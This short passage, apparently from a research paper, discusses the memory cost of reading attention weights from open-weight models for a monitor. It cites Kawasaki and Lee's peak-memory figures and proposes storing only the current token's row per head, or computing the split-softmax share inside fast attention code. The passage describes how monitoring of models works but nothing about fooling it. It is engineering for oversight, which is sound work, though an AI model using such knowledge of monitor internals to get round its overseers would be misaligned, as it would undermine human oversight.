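Reading attention weights from open-weight models can take a lot of memory, because researchers usually replace fast attention programs such as FlashAttention with slower code that stores the full table of weights. In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens, while the hidden-state classifier needed 2.2 GB. The table grows with the square of the input length, so at 100,000 tokens it would be about 2,400 times as large, or roughly 19,000 GB.

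But a monitor needs only one row of the table per head, the weights from the current token. For a model with 336 heads, such as Qwen2-1.5B, those rows would take up about 134 MB at 100,000 tokens, with four bytes per weight. Kawasaki and Lee suggest this shortcut but did not build it. Fast attention code can also compute π for split-softmax using an extra value entry, which would give a monitor the share directly.
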